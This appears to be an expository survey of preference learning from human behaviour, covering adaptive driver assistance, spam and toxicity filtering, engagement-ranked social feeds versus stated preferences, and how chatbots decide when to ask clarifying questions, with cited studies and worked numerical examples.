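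People who use driver assistance already correct their cars without being asked any questions. Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, studied a system that controls a car's speed while the driver steers. The system slows the car for bends, and its original version never plans a speed above the limit. The driver can press a pedal or change the set speed with a lever, but the original version doesn't save these changes, so the driver has to repeat them on the next trip.

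In an earlier road study by some of the same researchers, most interventions were voluntary speed adjustments when other traffic was not a factor. Drivers often intervened at a few bends on their commute but not at similar bends elsewhere. The new system therefore learns a speed for each place rather than a general driving style.

The car cannot just replay what the driver did. In one recording from the road study, the driver pressed the accelerator four times as the car slowed for two lower speed limits in a row. The car began to slow again between presses. The driver said afterwards that they had wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly, but copying their driving would have reproduced the four bursts of speed. People also react late and often press harder than they need to.

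The system adjusts each press in three steps:

1. It stretches the recorded press backwards along the road by half its length, to make up for the driver's delay. The start moves by no more than three seconds of driving, and by less near sharp bends.
2. It shifts the speeds so that the stretched section joins up with the driving before it.
3. It averages the result with the car's own plan, to make up for overreaction, and smooths out what remains.

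If a driver presses the accelerator from the 100-metre mark to the 160-metre mark, the system adjusts the recording so that the press starts at 70 metres. Where the car planned 70 km/h and the adjusted recording shows 80, the system changes the plan to 75. If the driver speeds up to 80 again on the next trip, the plan rises to 77.5. The system directly copies changes made with the lever, because the driver uses it to set the speed they want.

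Schwager and colleagues tested the system with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a moving simulator. Each person drove the same 4.5-kilometre country road, first with the original system and then with the learning one. With each system, they could intervene on two drives, then did a final drive without interventions before rating the system.

| | Original system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
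| Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speed and acceleration, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal pressed | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with the set speed changed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

For the learning system, the last row counts only new changes, because the car remembered the old ones. Much of the fall in interventions therefore came from remembering the lever setting, which required no interpretation. The time spent pressing a pedal is a better test of the three steps, and it fell by almost half.

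Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Everyone used the original system first, because the learning system needed those drives as training data, so people knew the road and the simulator better when they tried the learning system. The researchers had also told them that the systems adjusted to drivers' preferences in some way. Each session lasted only an hour, so the experiment could not show whether drivers would eventually stop intervening.

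The learning system also treated every pedal press as a preference, including accidental ones. Drivers who pressed a pedal by mistake found it difficult and irritating to undo what the car had learned. Schwager and colleagues suggest sorting interventions by their likely cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several trips. This would filter out slips but make the car learn more slowly.

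Six people were less satisfied with the learning system overall, although only three preferred the original system's speeds. Several said they had rated the learning system lower because it gave no explanation of its behaviour. The display might show 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier press. A person who does not know that the car is learning may also misread its behaviour and then give feedback that is harder to interpret.

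Porsche's system applies a correction to earlier moments, but a correction can also apply to what the car was about to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show a human supervisor where the car is heading so that they can step in before it gets into trouble. If the supervisor steers left, the system assumes that they would prefer steering left to the car's own action, both now and for the next few predicted moments. It trains on all these preferences, and in simulated driving it needed fewer corrections than an earlier method.

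The developer has to decide how far ahead to extend each correction. Steering left around a parked van is right for a second or so, but continuing would take the car into oncoming traffic. If the developer doesn't extend the correction far enough, the system learns little about the dangerous moments that the supervisor prevented, but if the developer extends it too far, the system learns preferences that the supervisor never had.

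### Takeovers, instructions and sliders

Developers can also use takeovers to find situations where driving style matters, even if they do not copy what the driver did. On an empty road, an aggressive driver and a cautious one may behave alike. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Li, Ren and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, first searched by hand for situations where driving styles differ, but this was too slow. They then sorted drivers' takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used these to find similar situations in a large collection of drives.

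They built a set of 4,489 clips of aggressive driving from these situations and used it to retrain a model that plans a car's path. Five professional annotators then compared the old and new plans, without knowing which was which, in 199 situations that the researchers had picked because the old model clearly missed the aggressive style. The annotators judged that the new plan matched the style at least as well as the old one 75% of the time. The figure was 65% for a model that learned from the same clips by plain imitation. They judged only whether a plan was aggressive, not whether they would want to ride in the car.

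Passengers may want different things on different trips, and may want to say so directly. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a driver's long-term habits with plain-language instructions, such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work". The researchers recorded 30 people driving through 20 simulated situations and gave each a questionnaire about their background and driving. Their model learns which answers go with which driving habits, so it can estimate a new driver's style from the questionnaire alone.

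To teach the model what instructions mean, the researchers had a language model turn each one into a preferred speed and weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. Experts then checked the results. The trained car averaged 7.7 metres per second under aggressive instructions and 6.2 under conservative ones.

Ten people rated how closely the car's driving resembled recordings of four of the drivers. The average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an older method. This is good evidence that the model can reproduce a person's style, but Basu and colleagues' results suggest that some of those drivers might not choose their own style as passengers.

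Instructions such as "drive a bit faster" can also be ambiguous, so *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the user a slider that runs from −1 for cautious driving to 1 for aggressive driving. The system learns the scale from pairs of driving actions, using the same formula as a Bradley–Terry reward model, but the comparisons show which action is more aggressive, not which one people like. The user supplies the preference by moving the slider.

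To save money, Liu and colleagues used a rule instead of human raters. It counts driving as more aggressive if the car goes faster, uses more throttle, gets close to other vehicles or leaves the centre of its lane near them. The slider therefore can't be better than this rule. The researchers acknowledge that the same setting can feel aggressive in one situation and mild in another, so a user might have to keep adjusting the slider.

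### How far a rider's preference may go

Any car that adapts to its rider needs limits on what it will change. In Wang and colleagues' system, instructions can adjust safety, among other things. The car earns a safety reward if its *time to collision*, the time before it would hit something at current speeds, stays above a threshold, and an aggressive instruction lowers that threshold. In simulated tests, the car successfully completed 67.4% of routes under aggressive instructions and 71.6% under conservative ones. Even the lower figure was slightly better than the base model's, but the aggressive style still reduced safety or reliability to some extent.

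The original system never plans to drive faster than the law allows, but Porsche's learning version may do so after a driver has repeatedly pressed the accelerator. A preference for speed could then override a rule that the developer meant to be fixed.

A points system can lead to similar trades. On Waymo's scale, a path loses 2 points for one safety problem, and the same for unnecessary braking combined with slow progress. Raters can deduct more for combined faults, but a car trained only to maximise the score could still choose a path with a safety problem over one with two minor faults.

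A stricter design would rule out unsafe and illegal paths first, then use the rider's preference to choose among the rest. Suppose a car must always stay at least two seconds from a collision. A rider in a hurry could have it accelerate harder or take a faster route, but not overtake through a gap that left only one and a half seconds. The developer would still have to choose the limit, and one that is too cautious could leave the car stuck behind a parked van.

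That choice also affects other people on the road. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the original model stayed behind pedestrians or cyclists, while the retrained one planned to pass them by moving into the oncoming lane. A rider might accept the extra risk to save time, but we can't tell from the rider's feedback whether the other people on the road would accept it too.

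## How filters and feeds infer wants from clicks and reports

A click on "Report spam" doesn't show the person's reason, since the message may be a fraud or just an unwanted newsletter. Mail filters and social media feeds still rely on such clicks because people make them anyway while reading, so nobody has to pay a rater.

### From a spam report to a filter

A statistical spam filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or good. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) describes two sources of labels in Microsoft's Hotmail service. Every day, Hotmail asked more than 200,000 volunteers to label a message picked at random from their own incoming mail. Ordinary users could press a junk button, which moved a message out of the inbox and reported it to the system.

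A spam filter can give each word in a message's subject and body a weight, then add up the weights to estimate the chance that the message is spam. If people label many messages containing "limited offer" as spam, training raises the weight of those words, and the filter catches more similar messages for everyone.

Reports are also an incomplete record of what people don't want. Users rarely see the messages that the filter has already moved to the junk folder, and many never press the report button. If a message gets no report, the user may have liked it or ignored it. Chang and colleagues tried two ways of interpreting unreported messages. Suppose a user receives 100 messages, the filter correctly catches 36 as spam, and the user reports another 4. The first way is to assume that the user reports all the spam that reaches the inbox, so 40% of their mail is spam. The second is to assume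 that the other 60 messages contain the same share of spam as mail in general. If that share is half, 70% of the user's mail is spam. In tests with simulated reports, the second assumption worked better when people reported little of their spam, and the first worked better when they reported most of it.

Some people label email dishonestly. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), written by a Microsoft manager, describes a lawsuit in which the company alleged that spammers had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate.

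### Mail that some people want and others report

Honest users can disagree about the same message. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) defines *gray mail* as messages that could reasonably be considered either spam or good. The paper cites an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited advertising from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider it spam. People also tire of mail they once wanted, and some companies keep sending it to people who have unsubscribed.

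Chang and colleagues measured how common gray mail was among 2.7 million messages that volunteers had labelled in April and May 2007. They grouped near-identical messages into mailings and kept those with at least five copies, which made up 31.7% of all messages. Among the messages in these mailings:

- 28.6% came from mailings that every recipient had labelled as spam.
- 4.6% came from mailings that every recipient had labelled as good.
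- 66.8% came from mailings that divided their recipients.

Some of the disagreements between recipients could be mistakes, so the researchers also made a stricter count, which included only mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients had called spam. These contained 25.4% of the messages. Gray mail therefore made up 8.1% of all messages by the stricter count and 21.2% by the broader one. The true share could be higher because the method missed small mailings.

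Gray mail made up a larger share of complaints as filters got better at catching real spam. The Register (2011) reported Microsoft's estimate that 75% of the mail Hotmail users identified as spam came from legitimate websites where they had signed up. If so, users were mostly reporting mail they no longer wanted, not fraud. Microsoft published the estimate while introducing new tools for gray mail, so it had an interest in showing the problem was large.

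Chang and colleagues tried treating the disagreement as error and replacing each label with the majority's verdict on that mailing. Replacing the training labels barely improved the filter, while replacing the test labels made it look much better, but only because the test no longer counted the minority's complaints. If 3 of 20 recipients call a mailing spam, the best single verdict is "good", but a filter that gives everyone that verdict is still wrong for those three people.

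A small minority can also affect what everyone else receives. Google tells bulk senders that, for their mail to be delivered as expected, they should keep spam reports below 0.1% of messages and never let them reach 0.3%. Three reports per 1,000 messages are enough to reach the upper limit, even if the other 997 recipients enjoyed the message. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* also says that marketing mail needs a one-click unsubscribe link and that senders must act on requests within 48 hours. Such a link could make spam reports more informative, because people who have merely lost interest could unsubscribe as easily as they could report spam.

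### A filter for each user

Chang and colleagues' own remedy was to combine the words in a message with the user's past labels. They used odds, which are the chance that a message is spam divided by the chance that it is not:

odds for this user = odds from the content × odds from the user's past mail ÷ odds for mail in general

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the general odds of spam are 1. A newsletter's words also give it a 50% chance of being spam, or odds of 1. A user who has labelled 80% of past mail as spam has personal odds of 4, so the newsletter's odds for that user are 1 × 4 ÷ 1 = 4, or an 80% chance. For a user who has labelled 20% as spam, the odds are 0.25, or a 20% chance. If the filter blocks everything above 70%, only the second user gets the newsletter.

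The researchers tested this on nearly 1.9 million messages from senders whose mail had received both spam and good labels. When each filter was set so that it wrongly blocked 10% of good mail, the ordinary filter caught 38.2% of the spam and the personal version caught 60.8%. The personal version had a full set of labels from each user's earlier mail, which few real users would provide. In a simulation where people reported only a fifth of the spam that reached them, personalising raised the share of spam caught from 37% to 43%.

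The method stores only a few counts per user, so it is practical for a service with hundreds of millions of accounts. But the counts only measure how much spam a person gets, so the method would use the same personal odds for a cooking newsletter they love and a travel newsletter they hate. Chang and colleagues suggested adding lists of senders that each user accepts or blocks.

Other behaviour can provide more detail. A 2019 patent by Albers, Di Castro and colleagues, *Method and apparatus for predicting unwanted electronic messages for a user*, describes learning from what each user does with their messages. These actions can also mislead. *Shades of Gray*, a study of ambiguous email, cites a 2010 survey in which 57% of people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose, because they weren't sure whether it was spam. A filter that treated opening a message as a sign of interest would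 be wrong about them.

Yih and colleagues suggested that a mail service could detect gray mail and ask the user about it. They found that a filter's uncertainty was a poor way to detect gray mail, perhaps because a filter can also be uncertain when a spammer has disguised a message well. Training the detector on past mailings that recipients had disagreed about was more reliable. Even with an imperfect detector, training separate filters for gray mail and other mail reduced missed spam by roughly 2% to 6%.

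### Whose judgement an offensive-content filter follows

People also disagree about which comments are offensive, since one reader may see abuse where another sees a joke. Developers often ask several raters to judge each comment and train the filter on the majority's verdict. If they also test the filter against majority verdicts, they can overestimate how many people would agree with its decisions.

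Suppose raters all agree about 80 of 100 comments and split six to four on the other 20. A filter that always matches the majority scores 100% on the usual test, which treats the majority label as correct. But it matches individual raters' labels only 92% of the time, because four in ten raters disagree with the majority on each disputed comment.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures this gap by comparing a filter's predictions with each rater's stable opinion instead of the majority's. It first estimates how often raters contradict themselves, to separate random slips from stable opinions. On a task of detecting toxic comments, the filter's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1.

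Better training on the majority's verdicts would not close this gap, so somebody has to decide whose verdicts count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets a filter's operator make that decision openly. Its model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would judge a comment. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, for example by including more women or Black people, who are frequent targets of online harassment. The system then picks matching raters and combines their predicted verdicts.

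Suppose 30% of one group and 80% of another would call a comment offensive. If the first group makes up 90% of the raters, only 35% of all raters object, and the comment stays up. With a jury drawn equally from both groups, 55% object, and the filter removes the comment. When Gordon, Lam and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the filter's decisions. The method doesn't determine which jury is right, and its predictions could be poor for raters who have judged few comments.

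Users can also set filters for themselves, which avoids imposing one group's judgment on everybody. Gobo, a tool described in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), lets people filter posts from several social networks by qualities such as rudeness. Other tools offer keyword filters or sliders for toxicity. But *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that people rarely find such settings and tend to forget about them when they do. A personal filter also protects only the person who uses it, so someone who hides abusive comments about themselves doesn't stop others from reading them.

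### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Feeds depend even more on behaviour than filters do. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Researchers distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, from *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. Ranking by engagement relies on the two being close enough for behaviour to stand in for wants.

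Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine how this assumption can fail even if a platform's only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current post or video. If the item appeals to this self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. It also decides whether to open the app, based on whether the whole visit is likely to be worthwhile.

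Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item grabs the impulsive self.

If the user opens the app, the averages for a visit are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

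benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the scrolling that follows. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.75. The reflective self wants 1/0.25 = 4 items on average, and each is worth 2 − 1 = 1 more than doing something else, for a benefit of 4. If p is 0.75, the user then scrolls through another 0.75/0.25 = 3 items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and each takes up time worth 1, so the net benefit is 4 − 3 = 1.

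| Chance that an item grabs the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, visits double in length and the user's benefit falls to zero. A platform that adjusts p to make visits as long as possible would therefore choose 0.8. Above that, the reflective self stops opening the app, so the platform sees use grow until the person suddenly quits.

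The length of a visit doesn't show which self is responsible for it. If p is 0 and q is 0.8, the user views 5 items on average, the same as in the second row of the table, but the benefit is 5 instead of 3. An A/B test that compared these two feeds by items viewed would show no difference.

Gripping content can be good for people in this model. If items that grab the impulsive self are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, the benefit rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, when visits average about 11.5 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to p = 0.5, and a platform needs other evidence to know whether it has passed that point.

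Return visits could provide some of that evidence, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Some recommender researchers already use them this way. But people also open apps out of habit, so the signal is imperfect. The model also assumes that the reflective self's judgement is what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, but this one could be wrong about someone whose reflective self is too strict.

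Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring items they want to see less of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how hard this is when the reflective self controls whether to open an item but the impulsive self controls how long to stay. If a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a useful one for four, the platform gets more viewing by recommending tempting videos until the person opens them less than 40% of the time. Skipping a tempting video also gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so it is worthwhile only for people who plan far enough ahead. Shirali proves that a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for the user, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to plan.

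### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

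The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied for the recent tweets.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| The author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| The author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| The reader feels happy | +0.12 |
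| The reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| The reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| The reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, which suggests that they preferred the ranking. When asked, however, people preferred it only slightly overall and preferred the chronological feed for political tweets. The comparison between the feeds also takes into account whom people chose to follow, so following angry people can't fully explain why the ranked tweets were angrier.

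Milli and colleagues measured the effects on readers immediately after each tweet, and the effects were mostly small. They note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups. Their own participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged, gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much as before towards the other.

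The researchers changed the rule so that, when several tweets had the same score, it chose the ones without hostility towards a political group instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The new rule still follows users' answers, and uses the researchers' judgement only when those answers show no preference.

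The pool in this study contained 20 tweets, about half of them from Twitter's own ranking. A real platform could choose from far more, and people might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if the pool contained more of them.

### Newer evidence on the gap

Kim and colleagues studied the gap between what Americans aged 18 to 24 engage with and what they want in their feeds. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not engage with such posts more often.

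The study can't show how common the gap is. The researchers wanted to interview people who had it, so they excluded four who didn't, and their final sample had only 20 participants. The instructions may also have widened the gap, since they asked for quick reactions in the first task and an ideal in the second. The interviews are more useful for understanding how a feed can infer the wrong preferences. One participant liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received many similar ones.

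A larger study, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), used six months of records from a news app to compare the interests in 1,583 user profiles with 17,512 clicks on articles. People's stated interests matched their reading better than chance, but covered only some of the categories they read most. Breaking news can draw readers to topics they don't normally follow, and an app's layout affects what they notice, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that people lacked self-control. Only 11.3% of the clicked articles had appeared in the user's recommendation list that day, compared with the 9.1% expected by chance. Many of the other clicks came through routes such as headlines, category pages and notifications. The app recorded only that someone had opened an article, not whether they had read it.

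Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick reactions dominate behavioural data because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. The feed then shows more of what people reacted to, which produces more reactions of the same kind. Lerman presents no new data but describes an earlier experiment, MusicLab, that shows how such a loop can work. When a website ranked unknown songs by past downloads, a few songs became far more popular than the rest. The most popular songs differed between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. A download therefore reflected partly the person's taste and partly the site's ranking.

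### Surveys, controls and written interests

Platforms can ask people directly, but not about every post. Barua and colleagues note that surveys inside a feed usually produce answers that are too few and too general to reveal an individual's preferences. Buttons such as "Not interested" give more specific information and resemble the costly signal in Shirali's model, but people rarely use them, partly because they can't see what the buttons do.

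Barua and colleagues therefore built Compass, an add-on for YouTube Shorts that helps people express their preferences while they watch. A user can ask for more science facts, for example, or fewer video game clips. The add-on sometimes asks whether a video fits a preference, and it suggests new preferences based on what the user does. If someone watches several game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to avoid such clips. Compass then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own recommendations change too.

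In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used Compass and the rest used a version in which they had to write their preferences and start each adjustment themselves. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% with the other version. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the other group 0.14 times. Both groups could change their feeds, so the result suggests that reminders and automatic adjustments matter a great deal. But the trial was very small, and Compass suggested some of the preferences, so it may have influenced what people said they wanted.

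Meta has tried a similar idea on a much larger scale. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe a system on Instagram and Facebook that shows people a list of their interests in plain language and lets them edit it. It works in four steps:

1. A language model looks at a user's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "painting".
2. The system checks each proposal against the user's history and drops those with too little support.
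3. The user sees some of the remaining interests and can remove them or add others.
4. The system looks for videos that match the edited list. The user's edits override anything it infers later.

When 393 people reviewed 7,261 of the interests on their lists, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. They often rejected the others because their behaviour had misled the system. In 41% of rejections, the person had viewed the content without being interested in it, and in 29%, the interest had been temporary. A list in plain words lets people see and correct these mistakes, which an ordinary feed would hide.

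The edits also changed what people saw. On average, users received a matching video for 79.6% of newly added interests on the same day. To test whether the system caused this, Meta randomly assigned some users to a version without the parts that act on edits, and their same-day delivery rate was 33.5 percentage points lower. Removing unwanted topics was harder. A stronger filter reduced the same-day reappearance of removed topics by 11.8% compared with the existing filter, but some still came back.

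It is less clear whether people were happier with the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and skipped them within three seconds slightly more often. A feed that maximised viewing time would therefore show people less of what they had requested, while one that maximised likes would show them more. The comparison was not an experiment, so the differences could reflect the topics people added or the quality of the matching videos.

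### When stated preferences mislead

These remedies all assume that people's answers are a better guide to what they want than their behaviour is, but people may say what they think they should want. Someone who asks for documentaries and then skips them may have poor self-control, or may never have wanted documentaries much. Meta's viewing figures fit both explanations.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by asking participants to design a feed for a fictional person instead of themselves. Participants chose more trustworthy sources than a feed ranked by engagement did, and about the same mix of political views. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, using people's answers about their own feeds to choose tweets removed many from the other political side. The two studies used different people and posts, so the reason for the difference is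 unclear. Designing a feed for someone else may also reveal what people think a good feed should contain rather than what they would choose to read.

Considered answers can also express prejudices that people are comfortable with. Milli and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced the amount of content from people's own racial or religious group. In their own study, it increased the amount from people's own political group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a deliberate preference as well as a quick reaction. If so, a platform that wants people to see opposing views would need another justification, because it couldn't claim to be giving users what they had asked for.

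Barua and colleagues argue that what someone wants from a feed can be vague, involve competing goals and change over time. A preference someone writes in January may be out of date by March, but a system that always gives it priority would keep following it until the person remembered to change it.

One compromise, an earlier method described by Milli and colleagues, counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they value. If people usually say they want more of the posts they share but not of the posts they linger on, the feed would give weight to sharing and little to lingering. A platform would need survey answers from only some users about some posts, and could apply the results to everyone else. But any bias in those answers would carry over into the weights. If people exaggerate their interest in serious news, the feed would give extra weight to whatever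 behaviour goes with serious news.

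## When to ask the user what an unclear request means

A chatbot can ask users what they want, whereas a feed has to infer most of it from their clicks. But questions take up the user's time, and many requests are clear enough without them. Guessing can also cause problems, and not only for the user. Zhang and colleagues examined comparisons on which raters disagreed, and unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of them.

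### Weighing a guess against a question

A request is evidence about what the user wants, but it usually doesn't state it completely. Suppose a user types "make this shorter" under a two-page letter, and that half of the people who shorten such letters want one page and half want one paragraph. Of those who want one page, 70% would use these words. Of those who want one paragraph, only 30% would, because most of them would ask for a summary. So out of 100 people, 35 would type "make this shorter" and mean one page, and 15 would type it and mean one paragraph. The probability that this user wants one page is therefore 35/50, or 70%.

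The system can now compare acting with asking. Suppose the right version is worth 10 points to the user, the wrong one is worth −5, and asking a question subtracts 1 point.

- Writing the one-page version straight away is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 on average.
- Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, as long as the user's reply settles the matter.

So the system should ask. A wrong guess leaves the user 15 points worse off than a right one, so asking, which takes away 1 point, is better whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 1/15. Once the system is more than about 93% sure, it should act without asking.

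That threshold depends heavily on what a mistake costs.

| Situation | Right guess | Wrong guess | Cost of asking | Act if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening a letter | 10 | −5 | 1 | 93.3% |
| The same, for a user in a hurry | 10 | −5 | 3 | 80% |
| The same, if the user can easily correct a wrong draft | 10 | 8 | 1 | 50% |
| Deleting files | 10 | −100 | 1 | 99.1% |

An older version of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, gives an example of the last kind. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Asking the user what they meant would have taken a few seconds, and correcting the assistant afterwards would not bring the files back.

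Sometimes one action is acceptable under every reading. A system could send both versions of the letter, which might be worth 8 to the user because they have to look at two. Sending both is worse than asking if a question reduces the value to the user by 1, but better if it reduces it by 3. In other cases, the same action is best under every reading. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group choosing an apartment without having settled one of its preferences. If the same apartment is best either way, the system doesn't need to ask about that preference.

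This is why the most informative question is not always the best one. A chatbot that chose questions the way the car researchers chose pairs of drives might ask which of two equally likely preferences the user has, even when it would recommend the same apartment either way.

### Estimating what a question is worth

Real requests don't come with a list of readings and their probabilities. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model to supply them. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training and works as follows:

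1. The language model proposes several things the user might want, given the conversation so far (five, in the tests on ambiguous questions).
2. It scores how well each one fits the conversation, and the scores become weights.
3. It drafts one or more possible actions and rates each against every reading. The weighted average of the ratings is the value of acting now.
4. It drafts several questions. For each, it picks a reading at random according to the weights, simulates the reply of a user who has that reading in mind, updates the weights, and works out how good the best action would then be.
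5. It subtracts the cost of the question and the reply. If the best question is still worth more than acting now, it asks.

The developer sets the penalties. In the tests on ambiguous questions, a message had no penalty up to a word limit, and beyond that limit the penalty grew with the message's length.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an assistant prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, close to the result of an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh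 as many questions. Even with the examples, REVOIR failed to satisfy nearly half of the preferences.

In a second test, with ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared REVOIR with a variant that asked whichever question would reduce its uncertainty most. When both used GPT-5.4-mini, the variant got similar results but asked more questions. When the researchers also let the simulated user correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, as the letter example suggests it should. The other methods needed more questions and corrections in total.

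Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions about unclear requests when given more room to think. Their answers improved only a little, and not consistently. The models seemed to spend the extra effort on writing a better answer to the interpretation of the request they had already chosen.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose main use is to set up a better one.

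### Teaching a model to interview people

The earlier approach, which *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) called GATE, was to tell a language model to interview the user. The model writes its own questions and the user replies in their own words, so an interview can bring up considerations that nobody had listed in advance. For example, it could reveal that one person who wants articles about tennis follows the professional tour, while another wants a better backhand. The paper found that such interviews captured people's preferences "(sometimes) more accurately and with less effort" than methods such as having them label examples. GATE relied on prompting alone, and the paper suggested adding explicit estimates of uncertainty, which REVOIR now does.

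STaR-GATE, a 2024 method by Andukuri and colleagues, trained models to ask questions that lead to good answers. A model held many practice conversations with simulated users, and another model, which knew those users' preferences, wrote good final answers. The researchers then trained the first model on the conversations that most raised the probability of those answers. But STaR-GATE assumed that the conversation ended once the assistant had answered, so the model could not learn that a user might just correct a mistake.

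In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use a limited number of questions well. They chose image generation, where a request always leaves something out. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, an assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The question about the table is more useful if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

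The researchers started with long, detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details of each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what was asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained. It held 32 conversations for each request, and training made the choices in the more successful ones more likely.

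When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Without any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the gain came from asking rather than from better guessing. When the researchers let it decide how many questions to ask, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details.

They then tried it with 76 people in a preregistered study. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request meant to reproduce it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15.

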